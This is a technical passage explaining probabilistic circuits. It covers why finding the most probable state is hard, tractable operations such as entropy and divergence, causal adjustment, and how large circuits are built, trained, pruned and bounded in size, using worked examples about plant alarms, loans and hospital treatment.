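The most probable state is that both alarms sound, with probability 0.54. The usual shortcut, max-product, does not find it. Max-product keeps only the largest weighted child of each sum node, then follows those children down from the root to read off a state. Here the candidates are 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the planned shutdown and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for each fault, so max-product keeps the planned shutdown and returns the state in which neither alarm sounds. It fails because both faults contribute to the probability that both alarms sound, and max-product counts only one of them.

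On the loan circuit, the same shortcut happens to find the right state (an approved applicant from outside district A), but gives it a value of 0.216 instead of 0.522. One more pass corrects the value. The corrected value shows that no other state is more probable only if it is at least one half.

Max-product is exact if the circuit is deterministic as well as decomposable. Peharz explains that a deterministic sum equals its largest term, because the others are zero. At a product node, the program can combine the children's best states. In the deterministic version of the loan circuit, the candidates are 0.69 × 0.757 = 0.522 and 0.31 × 0.735 = 0.228, and the larger one gives the correct state and value.

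Poon and Domingos used max-product to fill in missing parts of images, on circuits that were not deterministic. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, pointed out that nobody had proved the method correct, and proved it for deterministic circuits. These include "augmented" circuits, where each sum node's choice of child becomes an explicit hidden variable. In an augmented circuit, however, max-product returns the most probable combination of observed and hidden values. In the plant example, that combination is a planned shutdown with no alarm. Dropping the hidden value, the planned shutdown, leaves "no alarm", which is not the most probable observed state.

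Peharz and colleagues also found that Poon and Domingos's version favours the shallower parts of a circuit. Suppose the root gives weight 0.4 to a component with no further sum nodes and 0.6 to a component that splits its weight equally between two parts. If both parts put all their probability on the same state, that state has probability 0.6. Max-product scores it at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it can instead choose a state from the shallow component with a score of 0.4.

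### Why finding the best state is hard

*Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) gives a short proof that MAP inference in these networks is NP-hard. The proof starts from the maximum independent set problem, which was already known to be NP-hard and is like inviting as many people as possible without inviting any two who quarrel.

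The proof turns the guest list into a circuit with one yes-or-no variable and one component per person. In Ann's component, Ann is invited with probability 1, anyone who quarrels with her with probability 0, and everyone else with probability 1/2. The weights make every component contribute the same amount, 1/c, to each state it allows. The probability of a state is therefore 1/c times the number of invited people who quarrel with no other guest. The most probable state maximizes this number, so it gives the host the best guest list.

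For example, suppose Ben quarrels with Ann and Cara, who get on with each other. The components for Ann, Ben and Cara have weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Inviting Ann and Cara has probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, while inviting any one person alone has probability 0.2. A general method for quickly finding the most probable state would also quickly solve the host's problem for any number of guests, and therefore every other problem in NP. The circuit in the proof is one sum node over products of single-variable distributions, so finding the most probable state is hard even for simple mixtures.

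Approximation is also hard in the worst case. For a mixture of k such components, max-product always finds a state at least 1/k as probable as the best one. Conaty and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a state within a factor of k^0.99 of the best, or within any other power of k below 1, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). One more layer of nodes makes the best possible guarantee exponentially weaker. If a deeper circuit takes 1,000 bits to write down, the proven guarantee for max-product is a factor of about 2^528, which is useless in practice.

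Results on learned circuits are more encouraging. Conaty and colleagues proposed a variant, argmax-product, where each sum node takes the best state found by each child and evaluates it on all the children together. In the shutdown example, the best state for the pressure-fault component is that both alarms sound. The full sum for that state is 0.54, and the program finds the right answer. The variant takes at most quadratic time, and its answer is never less probable than that of max-product. It can still miss a state that is not the best for any child. On circuits learned from ten real datasets, without evidence, its answers were between 1 and 1.62 times as probable as those of max-product. On circuits built from random versions of the guest problem, the average ratio reached 3.96.

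### Exact solvers and their limits

An exact solver has to search, but it can use the circuit's marginals to skip much of the search. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mei, Jiang and Tu, 2018) presents a solver that does this with branch-and-bound, like the search for discrimination patterns. Its bound is the branch's total probability, which no single state in the branch can exceed. Suppose the solver has already found the state with both alarms, which has probability 0.54. All shutdowns without a pressure alarm together have probability 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43, so the solver can drop them after one evaluation. A downward pass gives the totals for all such branches at once.

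The solver handled circuits with up to 1,000 variables and 150,000 edges within ten minutes. Circuits with millions of nodes are much larger. The bound also weakens as the number of variables grows, because the total for a branch includes the probabilities of more states. With 500 unspecified yes-or-no variables, it adds up the probabilities of as many as 2^500 states and may be far above the probability of any one of them. If the solver runs out of time, it returns the best state it has found, without proof that no better one exists.

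*Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) guarantees only that, with high probability, its answer is close to the best. It treats the search like the problem of finding the slot machine with the highest payout. Circuits suit sampling methods because they give the exact probability of each state drawn. A state with probability 0.05 has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. If the distinct states drawn so far have a total probability of 0.96, no unseen state can have a probability above 0.04. But with hundreds of variables, even the most probable state may have a probability of 10^−30, so sampling is unlikely to find it. *Learning to Condition* (2025) instead trains a neural network to predict which values belong to the best state and which values, once fixed, simplify the remaining search. Its tests used Bayesian networks and related models, so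 they don't show how much it would help on circuits.

### When some variables don't matter

The engineer may want the most likely pattern of alarms, whatever the cause of the shutdown. This is a marginal MAP question, which requires summing out some variables and then finding the most likely values of the others. It can be hard even on a deterministic circuit.

Suppose the records include the cause as a third observed variable. The circuit is now deterministic, because each value of the cause switches off two of the three components. Max-product correctly finds the most probable full record, a planned shutdown with no alarm, at 0.4. Summing out the cause gives back the original mixture, in which both alarms together have probability 0.54. The most probable alarm pattern therefore differs from the one in the most probable full record, and the circuit is no longer deterministic when it is time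 to maximise over the alarms. Choi and Darwiche use the same step in their hardness proof. If a type of circuit allowed both summing out and finding the most probable state in polynomial time, it would also allow marginal MAP in polynomial time, but marginal MAP is NP-hard even for very simple models.

On circuits without determinism, marginal MAP is no harder than finding the most probable state. Mei and colleagues showed how to convert the first problem into the second in linear time, by computing the sums first and storing them in the weights. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) makes the search easier by removing the often large parts of the circuit that cannot affect the solution.

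Marginal MAP becomes easy if the circuit is deterministic with respect to the variables of interest, meaning that fixing those variables leaves at most one non-zero child at every sum node that depends on any of them. The shutdown circuit lacks this property, because when both alarms sound, the cause may still be a pressure fault or a cooling fault. In *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) show how to build circuits with this property for a chosen set of variables. They also prove that a circuit cannot have it for just any collection of sets of variables, so the builder has to know the important questions in advance. If neither of two sets contains the other, a sum node with the property for both must also have it for the variables the two sets share, or else give probability zero to some states.

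Summing out variables can destroy determinism. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024), in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, found that a published condition for marginal MAP and similar two-stage questions was too weak for this reason. Their counterexample is the circuit xy + xȳ, which is deterministic and has the value 1 in both states where X = 1. Summing out Y gives 2 for X = 1, but the published algorithm returned 1.

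### Finding the worst case

An auditor often wants to know the worst case, such as which combination of operating conditions makes an accident most probable. For any combination the auditor names, two passes through the circuit give the exact probability of an accident. If this takes a hundredth of a second, checking every combination takes about three hours for 20 yes-or-no conditions and about 350 years for 40.

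A plant operator can prove to an auditor that a dangerous combination exists by naming one, and the auditor can check it quickly. Proving that no combination is worse requires completing an exact search or building a circuit with the right kind of determinism.

Choi and Darwiche discuss an apparent paradox in which a smooth and decomposable circuit makes marginals easy to compute but leaves the most probable state hard to find, even though computing marginals is at least as hard as finding that state in Bayesian networks. They explain that such a circuit in effect stores the answers to exponentially many marginal questions but not the most probable state. Someone who compiled the circuit from a Bayesian network can go back and use the compilation algorithm to find that state, but this option doesn't exist for a learned circuit.

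Some worst-case searches are also limited to choices that satisfy a set of rules. For example, an auditor might ask whether any operating plan that the safety manual permits has an accident probability above 1%. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) answers such questions by combining a logical search with circuits. After each choice, the program updates upper and lower bounds on the relevant probabilities, and it backtracks if the bounds show that the choices so far cannot meet the requirements. The search is exact but can still take exponential time.

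### Comparing and transforming distributions

An auditor may also want one number for a whole distribution, such as its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is. Or they may want to know how much the circuits from before and after retraining differ. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) splits many such calculations into simple steps to work out what each calculation requires. To compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, a program divides one circuit by the other, takes the logarithm, multiplies by the first circuit and sums the result over all states. The sum is easy to compute only if the earlier steps produce a decomposable circuit.

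The table covers only smooth, decomposable circuits. Many of its conditions require two circuits to be compatible, meaning that their product nodes split shared sets of variables in the same way. A structured-decomposable circuit is compatible with itself.

| Quantity | Sufficient condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two circuits | Compatible | #P-hard, even if both are structured-decomposable and deterministic |
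| Square or other fixed whole-number power | Structured-decomposable or deterministic | #P-hard |
| Reciprocal | Deterministic | #P-hard, even if structured-decomposable |
| Logarithm | Deterministic | #P-hard, even if structured-decomposable |
| Shannon entropy | Deterministic | coNP-hard (as hard as proving that a search has no solution) |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Compatible and both deterministic | #P-hard without determinism |
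| Total squared difference | Compatible | #P-hard |

Determinism matters for logarithms for the same reason as for max-product. If only one term of a sum is non-zero, the logarithm of the sum is the logarithm of that term. The logarithm of a product is always a sum of logarithms. In the deterministic loan circuit, the entropy is therefore the uncertainty about approval plus the average remaining uncertainty about the district, or 0.89 + 0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.83 = 1.70 bits. In the three-component version, computing the entropy requires the logarithm of a sum of three non-zero terms, which can't be separated into logarithms of the individual terms.

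These results limit how an auditor can compare circuits from before and after retraining. If the two circuits are compatible but not deterministic, their squared difference is easy to compute, but their Kullback-Leibler divergence generally is not. Averaging two deterministic circuits usually gives a circuit that is not deterministic, and representing the average as a deterministic circuit is NP-hard.

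When the conditions hold, the calculations are practical. Vergari and colleagues tested them on deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits learned from 20 datasets, and most of the calculations took less than a second. The slowest, a divergence calculation that produced a circuit with more than three million edges, took just over a minute.

They also showed that few other operations could join the list, because an operation that passes through sums or products in this way must be a linear function, a power, a logarithm or an exponential. Even exponentials are #P-hard for most circuits. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression is none of these, which fits the earlier finding that its exact average is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues extended the approach to circuits that use other pairs of operations, such as "maximum" and "times", or the logical "or" and "and".

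### Events that tie variables together

A single pass can compute the probability only of events that restrict each variable separately. For example, no setting of the indicators picks out the shutdowns in which exactly one of two alarms sounded, because allowing both values of both alarm variables also includes the cases where neither or both sounded.

With two variables, the user can evaluate "pressure only" and "temperature only" separately and add the results. This becomes impractical for an event such as "more than 50 of the 100 alarms sounded", which covers about 6 × 10^29 states. But this event depends only on the number of alarms that sounded, so its probability can be computed efficiently. Instead of one number, each node returns a list with the probability that none of the alarms in its scope sounded, that one did, that two did, and so on. A sum node takes the weighted average of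 its children's lists. A product node combines its children's lists by convolution. For example, to get the probability of three alarms in total across two children, it adds the probabilities of 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0.

In the pressure-fault component, the list for the pressure alarm is (0, 1) and the list for the temperature alarm is (0.1, 0.9). Their convolution is (0, 0.1, 0.9). The cooling-fault component gives the same list, and the planned shutdown gives (1, 0, 0). The weighted average is (0.4, 0.06, 0.54), so exactly one alarm sounds with probability 0.06.

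The method works on any smooth and decomposable circuit, and each list has at most one more entry than there are variables. It also covers "more alarms than operators" if each alarm counts as +1 and each operator as −1. But if every variable has its own weight with many digits, such as a sum of money, the lists can become exponentially long, and the exact calculation is #P-hard in general.

Computing the exact probability that an arbitrary logical constraint holds is #P-hard, even if all variables are independent fair coins. Every state of n coins has probability 1/2^n, so the probability that a constraint holds is the number of states that satisfy it divided by 2^n. Computing it therefore requires counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is the standard #P-hard problem. The circuit for the coins is a single product node, so the difficulty comes entirely from the constraint.

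One option is to translate the constraint into a circuit as well. Vergari and colleagues describe how a program can multiply this circuit by the distribution's circuit and sum the result, provided the two are compatible and the constraint's circuit is deterministic. Determinism ensures that each satisfying state counts only once. The translation may take exponential time and produce an enormous circuit, but an auditor who has a compact circuit can reuse it for many questions.

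### Effects of interventions

Some questions can't be answered from the distribution, however much computing power the auditor has. In the loan circuit, 67.2% of applicants from district A get approval, compared with 69.6% of those from elsewhere. These figures don't show whether moving to district A would change an applicant's chance of approval. If the bank uses the address in its decision, the move might lower that chance. The gap could also arise because the bank looks only at income and incomes differ between districts, in which case the move would change nothing. Both explanations are consistent with the same four probabilities.

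The auditor needs a causal diagram showing which variables directly affect which others to answer such a question. Suppose half of a hospital's pneumonia patients are severe cases, and doctors give an aggressive treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With the treatment, 30% of severe and 5% of mild patients die. Without it, 50% of severe and 10% of mild patients die. Overall, 25% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients, so the treatment looks harmful.

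If the diagram shows that severity is the only common cause of treatment and death, the auditor can correct for it with the backdoor adjustment:

P(death | do(treatment)) = Σ P(severity) × P(death | treatment, severity)

The "do" means someone sets the treatment regardless of severity. The formula weights each level of severity by its share among all patients, while ordinary conditioning uses its share among treated patients. If everyone received the treatment, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% would die, compared with 30% if nobody did.

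With one adjustment variable, a circuit can evaluate each term of the sum separately, but with 50 yes-or-no variables the sum has about 10^15 terms. Wang and Kwiatkowska proved that computing the sum over many variables is #P-hard even on circuits that are both structured-decomposable and deterministic. The formula divides by the joint probability of the treatment and adjustment variables. Computing this probability requires summing out the outcome, which can destroy the determinism that division needs.

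Their solution is a structured-decomposable circuit that is deterministic with respect to the treatment and adjustment variables together. The adjustment then takes quadratic time and produces a new circuit that covers every treatment and outcome. Wang and colleagues reduced this to linear time for circuits that are also deterministic with respect to the adjustment variables alone, and these circuits don't need to be structured-decomposable. Both methods require choosing the treatment and adjustment variables before building the circuit, so an auditor who receives an ordinary learned circuit usually can't use them.

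Wang and Kwiatkowska compared their method with estimating the conditional probabilities by counting records, using 1,000 records from each of five known Bayesian networks. With four adjustment variables, counting was much more accurate, with an error of 0.014 against the circuit's 0.269 on one network and 0.022 against 0.180 on another. With 13 or more, the circuit did better. On the largest problem, with 202 adjustment variables, its error was 0.038, compared with 0.098 for counting, and the calculation took 7.9 seconds. The adjustment was exact, so the circuit's errors came from the distribution it had learned.

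In these tests the researchers knew the correct causal diagram because they had generated the data from it. An auditor would have to base the diagram on experiments or knowledge of the subject. A circuit can help rule out some diagrams, for instance if two variables are dependent in the circuit but the diagram implies they are independent. It cannot distinguish between diagrams that allow the same distributions, such as one where X1 causes X2 and one where X2 causes X1.

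## How are circuits with millions of nodes built and trained?

Researchers have trained some circuits with more than ten million nodes and others with about two billion edges. To build a circuit this large, a program first fixes the structure, meaning which nodes exist and which feed into which. It then adjusts the weights until the circuit gives the training data a high probability. The program can learn the structure from the data, but most large circuits follow a pattern chosen in advance, which limits what an auditor can learn by looking at a node.

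### Structures that record decisions about the data

LearnSPN, which Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos published in 2013, works on a table with one row per record and one column per variable. It first tests whether the columns fall into groups that are independent of each other. If they do, it creates a product node with one child per group. If they don't, it clusters similar rows and creates a sum node with one child per cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the rows. It repeats this on each smaller table until it reaches single columns, which become input nodes.

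Suppose a plant has records of 100 shutdowns. Both alarms sounded in 54 of them, only the pressure alarm in 3, only the temperature alarm in 3 and neither in 40. Each alarm sounded in 57 records, so if the two were independent, both would have sounded in about 32. The actual number is far higher, so LearnSPN clusters the rows. Suppose it separates the 40 records with no alarm from the other 60. Among those 60, each alarm sounded 95% of the time, and independence predicts 60 × 0.95² = 54.15 records with both. This almost exactly matches the data, so LearnSPN creates a product node. With p and t as the indicators for the two alarms, the finished circuit is

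0.4p̄t̄ + 0.6(0.95p + 0.05p̄)(0.95t + 0.05t̄)

An auditor can read from this circuit that no alarm sounds in 40% of shutdowns, and that in the rest each alarm sounds 95% of the time, independently of the other. But the circuit describes the table, which may differ from what happens in the plant. In the earlier shutdown example, the same frequencies came from three causes, and LearnSPN has merged two of them, pressure faults and cooling faults, into one cluster.

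Ju (2026) points out in *SymCircuit* that LearnSPN is greedy and never revisits a split, so an early mistake stays in the circuit. Researchers usually score such circuits by the average logarithm of the probability the circuit gives to unseen records, where values closer to zero are better. In Ju's tests, LearnSPN scored −6.093 on NLTCS, a survey with 16 yes-or-no variables, and about −12.98 on Plants, which has 69.

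### Structures fixed in advance

*HyperSPNs* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2021) describes how to build a random tensorized sum-product network, or RAT-SPN, without testing the data for independence. The program shuffles the variables and places them at the leaves of a binary tree. For each variable, it creates a few input distributions and a layer of sum nodes above them. Wherever two branches meet, it adds a layer of product nodes to combine them and another layer of sum nodes on top. It repeats this with other random orders and joins the copies, called replicas, under one sum node at the root.

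The sum layers are dense, so each sum node takes a weighted average of all the nodes in the layer below. If 1,024 hidden states feed 1,024 sum nodes, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A person reading one weight per second would need about twelve days to read them all.

With n variables, k nodes per layer and two input distributions per variable, one replica has (n − 2)k² + (2n + 1)k weights. For 1,000 variables and k = 10, ten replicas have about 1.2 million weights. Increasing k to 100 raises the total to about 102 million, because the size of a dense layer grows with the square of its width.

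Random structures can perform about as well as learned ones. Shih and colleagues trained a RAT-SPN with 40,050 weights that scored −6.02 on NLTCS, slightly better than LearnSPN scored in Ju's tests. On Plants, their RAT-SPN with 172,550 weights scored −13.41. LearnSPN did better there, making a typical test record about 1.5 times as probable. The scores come from separate experiments, so the small difference on NLTCS may not be meaningful.

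The main advantage of fixed structures is speed. Peharz, who helped develop RAT-SPNs, recalls that his first attempts to run circuits in standard deep-learning software treated each node as a separate operation, which is inefficient on graphics processors. RAT-SPNs grouped nodes into vectors but were still about 50 times slower than an ordinary neural network of similar size. Their successors, Einsum networks, are only about five times slower, because they compute all the sums and products between two successive layers with one call to a standard function for multiplying arrays. Shih and colleagues mention Einsum networks with 9.4 million parameters.

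Hidden Chow-Liu trees combine the two approaches. The program measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other and connects all the variables in the tree that captures the most dependence. It then attaches a hidden variable to each observed one, moves the tree's connections to the hidden variables, and translates the result into a circuit with dense layers. The data therefore determine how the circuit splits the variables, but not what the hidden states represent.

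A common test is MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in 256 shades of grey. Researchers report the average number of bits a model needs to encode each pixel, so lower is better. A model that assigned every shade equal probability would need 8. *Sparse Probabilistic Circuits via Pruning and Growing* (Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck, 2022) reports 1.67 for a RAT-SPN and 1.20 for a hidden Chow-Liu tree, a difference of about 370 bits per image.

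### Software for billions of edges

In *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) introduced PyJuice, a program for training circuits on graphics processors. They found that sum layers take up nearly all the computing time, including 99% of the time for an upward pass in one circuit with about 150 million edges. Much of that pass was spent fetching the same product values from memory repeatedly, because most product nodes had 256 parents.

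PyJuice divides each layer into blocks. The processor fetches a product node's value once for a whole block of sum nodes and computes the block as a matrix multiplication. To save memory, PyJuice discards the product values after the upward pass and recomputes them during the downward pass.

The table shows the largest circuits in the speed tests and how long each took to process 60,000 training examples on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The rectangle-based structure comes from Poon and Domingos's work on images. A hidden Markov model is a chain of hidden states, one for each position in a text.

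| Structure | How it splits the variables | Nodes | Edges | Einsum network software | PyJuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SPN | At random | 930,000 | 132 million | 2,445 s | 13.8 s |
| Hidden Chow-Liu tree | By pairwise dependence | 1.42 million | 633 million | 5,654 s | 24.9 s |
| Poon and Domingos | Into image rectangles | 2.06 million | 2.03 billion | Out of memory | 203.7 s |
| Hidden Markov model | By position in the text | 388,000 | 1.17 billion | Not tested | 39.9 s |

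Larger circuits of the same design were only slightly better. Liu and colleagues trained several circuits on patches of ImageNet32, a set of small colour photographs, and scored them in bits per dimension (one colour value of one pixel), where lower is better. A hidden Chow-Liu tree with 40 million edges scored 4.36, and one with 174 million scored 4.33. A rectangle-based circuit scored 5.20, despite having 405 million edges. In these tests, how a circuit split its variables therefore mattered much more than how many edges it had.

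### How a circuit learns its weights

The usual training method is expectation-maximization (EM). For each training example, the program calculates what share of a sum node's value came from each child, and moves the node's weights towards those shares.

For an approved applicant from district A, the three children of the loan circuit's root contribute 0.09, 0.024 and 0.054, or shares of 0.536, 0.143 and 0.321. If the program moves the root's weights a tenth of the way towards these shares, the weights change from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.504, 0.194 and 0.302. In practice, the program averages the shares over a batch of examples before each step.

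These shares are examples of circuit flows, which Dang and colleagues explain in terms of how a program generates a random example from a circuit. The program picks one complete subcircuit, choosing a child at each sum node with probabilities given by the weights. An edge's flow for an example is the probability that the program used that edge, given that it generated that example. One upward and one downward pass compute the flows of all edges.

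Large circuits can overfit, fitting the training data closely but doing worse on new data. Shih and colleagues counter this by using a small neural network to generate the circuit's weights, which leaves about a fifth as many numbers to learn. Their method beat weight decay, a standard remedy that keeps weights small, on 18 of 20 datasets.

Two newer methods also change how the weights are learned. Anemone, a version of EM from 2025, limits how far each batch can shift the model. Ju reports that Anemone converges eight times as fast as Adam, the usual method for neural networks, but uses Anemone only for the weights of sum nodes. When Ju also applied it to the input distributions, the average log-probability fell from −5.37 to −25.30 early in training. Sharpness-aware training, which Suresh and colleagues adapted to circuits in 2026, favours weights that still fit the data well when they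 are changed slightly.

### Pruning and growing

Most weights in a dense circuit have very little effect. Dang and colleagues found that in an MNIST circuit with 2.18 million parameters, 95% of the parameters were below 0.05 and 54% were below 0.001.

An edge with a small weight isn't always safe to remove. If 90% of examples reach a sum node, an edge below it with a weight of 0.1 may carry 9% of all examples. An edge with a weight of 0.5 may carry just 0.5% if only 1% of examples reach its node. Dang and colleagues therefore remove the edges with the smallest total flow over the training data. They proved that this lowers the average log-probability by at most about the average flow removed. If the deleted edges carry a combined flow of 0.01 per example, the loss is at most about 0.01.

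Alternating pruning with further training removed 80% to 98% of the parameters, while the log-likelihood on the training data fell by at most 1%. A large circuit pruned to a given size also did better than one trained at that size from the start. But even removing 98% of 2.18 million parameters would leave about 44,000, so pruning alone does not make such a circuit readable.

The capacity saved by pruning can be used to improve the model by growing the circuit. Growing copies every node and connects old and new nodes in all combinations, which quadruples the number of parameters. Small random changes to the copied weights let the copies develop differently. Removing 75% of the edges and then growing the circuit returns it to its original size. Repeating these two steps improved the MNIST score from 1.20 to 1.14 bits per pixel, while the best neural model tested scored 1.27.

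Pruned circuits are harder to run quickly because their remaining edges form no regular pattern. PyJuice still runs them faster than earlier software, but its advantage shrinks when more than 90% of the edges are pruned.

### Hidden states from a neural network

EM usually starts from random weights and can settle on a poor solution, especially in a large circuit. Latent variable distillation, which Anji Liu, Honghua Zhang and Guy Van den Broeck introduced in 2022, uses a neural network to provide a better start. The network converts each image patch or stretch of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The method then clusters the embeddings and treats each cluster label as the observed state of a hidden variable, which makes the weights much easier to learn. Finally, it removes the labels and continues training on the original data.

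On ImageNet32, hidden Chow-Liu trees scored 4.82 bits per dimension without distillation and 4.39 with it. Liu and colleagues later removed some of distillation's advantage by using PyJuice to train a large circuit for longer and try more settings, reaching 4.33 without distillation. A more specialised form of distillation scored 4.06, and fine-tuning the whole circuit with PyJuice improved this to 4.04. In 2025, a circuit that started from random weights reached 4.01 with a new kind of sum layer.

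### Wider layers with fewer weights

*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) replaced dense sum layers with two sparser steps. For the layer with 1,024 hidden states, the states can be arranged in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns. The first step mixes the states within each column, which takes 32 × 32 weights per column, or 32,768 in all. The second does the same within each row. Every input can still reach every output, but the layer needs only 65,536 weights, a sixteenth of the original number.

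The idea came from multiplying two circuits, which produces sum layers with this pattern. The program can also train two small circuits on the same data and use their product to initialize a much larger one, whose weights it then adjusts freely.

The saving grows with layer width. Zhang and colleagues built a hidden Markov model for text with 524,288 hidden states. A dense layer of that width would have about 275 billion weights, while the two-step version has roughly 800 million. Dense layers perform slightly better at a given width, but the difference shrinks as layers get wider. The researchers could also drop up to 90% of the hidden-state values during evaluation without much loss.

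The table compares these circuits with neural models on text and images. Lower scores are better, and "at most" marks scores that are only upper bounds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, expressed as an equivalent number of equally likely options.

| Test | Zhang and colleagues' circuit | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.57 | Flow model 1.80; diffusion model at most 1.47 |
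| One Billion Word, perplexity | 190 | Diffusion model at most 40 |
| ImageNet32, bits per dimension | 4.62 | Flow model 4.09; diffusion model 3.72 |
| ImageNet64, bits per dimension | 4.33 | Flow model 3.81; diffusion model 3.40 |

The ImageNet32 score here is higher than 4.01 because the earlier figures used a colour conversion that loses some detail. The circuit is competitive on Text8, which has only 26 letters and a space, but far behind on text with a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces. The neural models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap to current systems is larger. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) compares circuits with large language models, which are even further ahead.

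The image circuits also cover only patches of 8 × 8 pixels, or 192 variables. An auditor can use such a circuit to compute the exact probability of a patch, but not to find out how the top of a photograph depends on the bottom.

### New ways to learn a structure

Some recent work has returned to learning structures from data. Ju's SymCircuit uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write a circuit as a sequence of symbols. At each step, the program blocks any symbol that would break smoothness or decomposability. The transformer first learns to imitate 60 circuits from LearnSPN and then receives rewards for circuits that fit the data well.

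SymCircuit scored slightly below LearnSPN on NLTCS (−6.105 versus −6.093) and well below it on Plants (−15.77 versus −12.98), though it was still improving on Plants when Ju stopped training.

Ju also sampled ten circuits from the system trained on NLTCS and compared their predictions. Differences in structure accounted for 85% of the estimated uncertainty, partly because the training settings encouraged more variety than the data alone would justify. The result is still a reason for caution when reading a learned structure, because another run might have split the same data differently.

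In *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026) give each child of a sum node a centre, which is a point in the space of possible inputs. The node uses only the child whose centre is closest to the input. This is easier to interpret than an ordinary mixture because each child covers the cases most similar to one typical case.

These regions usually make exact marginals intractable. For example, with centres at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the first child covers all points where X2 is greater than X1. The program can't integrate over the two variables separately, because the range allowed for one depends on the other. Sidheekh and Natarajan offer two solutions. The first approximates each region with boxes to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds. The second keeps marginals exact by choosing the nearest centre separately for each group of variables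 that a product node splits off.

Almost all the gains came from the inexact version. On a dataset of electricity use with six variables, it raised the average log-likelihood from 0.55 for a hidden Chow-Liu tree to at least 5.10, while the exact version stayed at 0.55. On a dataset with 43 variables, the bounds on the average log-likelihood were −26.46 and −8.95, too far apart to show whether the new circuit was better than the original, which scored −25.43.

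### What large circuits no longer record

The small LearnSPN circuit has a product node because the two alarms appeared to be independent when tested on shutdowns with at least one alarm. A product node in a RAT-SPN reflects only how the program shuffled the variables. It may separate pressure from temperature in one replica and keep them together in the next, regardless of how they are related in the plant. Training leaves these splits fixed, though it can adjust the weights around a bad one.

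Sum nodes lose information too. Each child of a LearnSPN sum node corresponds to a specific set of rows, which an auditor can look up. In a dense layer, all 1,024 sum nodes have the same 1,024 children and differ only in their weights. The numbering of the hidden states is also arbitrary. There are about 10^2,640 ways to reorder them, along with their weights, without changing any probability. State 17 in one training run therefore has no particular connection to state 17 in the next.

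The sparser layers of Zhang and colleagues add nodes between the two mixing steps. The connections of these nodes depend on each state's arbitrary position in the grid. The nodes reduce computation, but they weren't designed to represent anything in the data.

Hidden Chow-Liu trees leave more for an auditor to inspect. The auditor can see which variables the tree connects and judge whether those connections make sense, for example whether it links a pressure sensor to the valve beside it. The dense layers attached to the tree are as hard to read as any other dense layers. The auditor can use circuit flows to list the training records with the most flow through any node in these layers, but those records may have nothing recognisable in common.

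## Which distributions have no compact tractable circuit?

Every distribution over yes-or-no variables has a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit. One such circuit has a product node for each state and a sum node that adds them all up. With 100 variables, this circuit would have about 10^30 product nodes. It would still count as tractable, because queries take time polynomial in its size, but it would be too large to store.

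In *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, Martens and Medabalimi (2014) study which distributions a type of model can represent at a size polynomial in the number of variables. They call this the model's expressive efficiency. A lower bound on size applies to every circuit of a given type that represents the distribution, however it was trained. A circuit's size determines how long it takes to answer an auditor's question and how much the auditor has to read.

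### Why depth makes circuits smaller

Suppose a plant has 30 valves, the number of open valves is always even, and all states that obey this rule are equally likely. A flat mixture represents this distribution as a weighted sum of components that each treat the valves as independent. If a component allowed some valve to be either open or closed, it would also allow states with an odd number of open valves. Each component can therefore cover only one state, so the mixture needs 2^29, or 536,870,912, components.

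A deeper circuit processes the valves one at a time. For each valve, it has one node for "an even number open so far" and one for "an odd number open so far", and it computes both from the two nodes for the previous valve. The whole circuit has about 230 nodes.

Martens and Medabalimi proved that, for any fixed number of layers, some distributions have no compact smooth and decomposable circuit with that many layers but do have one with an extra layer. Adding layers helps much less once the depth reaches the order of (log n)² for n variables, which is about 100 layers for 1,000 variables.

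### An easy distribution with no small decomposable circuit

Some distributions have no compact smooth and decomposable circuit at any depth. Martens and Medabalimi found one whose marginals are easy to compute by another method, so hard marginals don't explain every case.

One example is a distribution over road networks that connect all the towns in a set without forming loops. With 30 towns, there are 435 possible roads, each a yes-or-no variable, and 30^28 (about 2 × 10^41) such networks, all equally likely. A theorem by Gustav Kirchhoff gives the number of networks as the determinant of a matrix, which a computer can calculate quickly. The probability that a particular road exists is the number of networks that include it divided by the total. Computing this probability takes on the order of n^1.19 steps for n possible roads.

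A smooth and decomposable circuit for the same distribution must grow exponentially with the number of towns if its weights are non-negative. The proof starts by rewriting the circuit as a sum of products, with the number of products at most polynomial in the circuit's size. Each product has two factors that cover separate sets of roads, and each set contains a substantial share of all the roads. Any selection of roads that one factor allows can be combined with any selection that the other allows. Because no term is negative, no term can cancel an invalid network that another allows, so every such combination must be a valid network.

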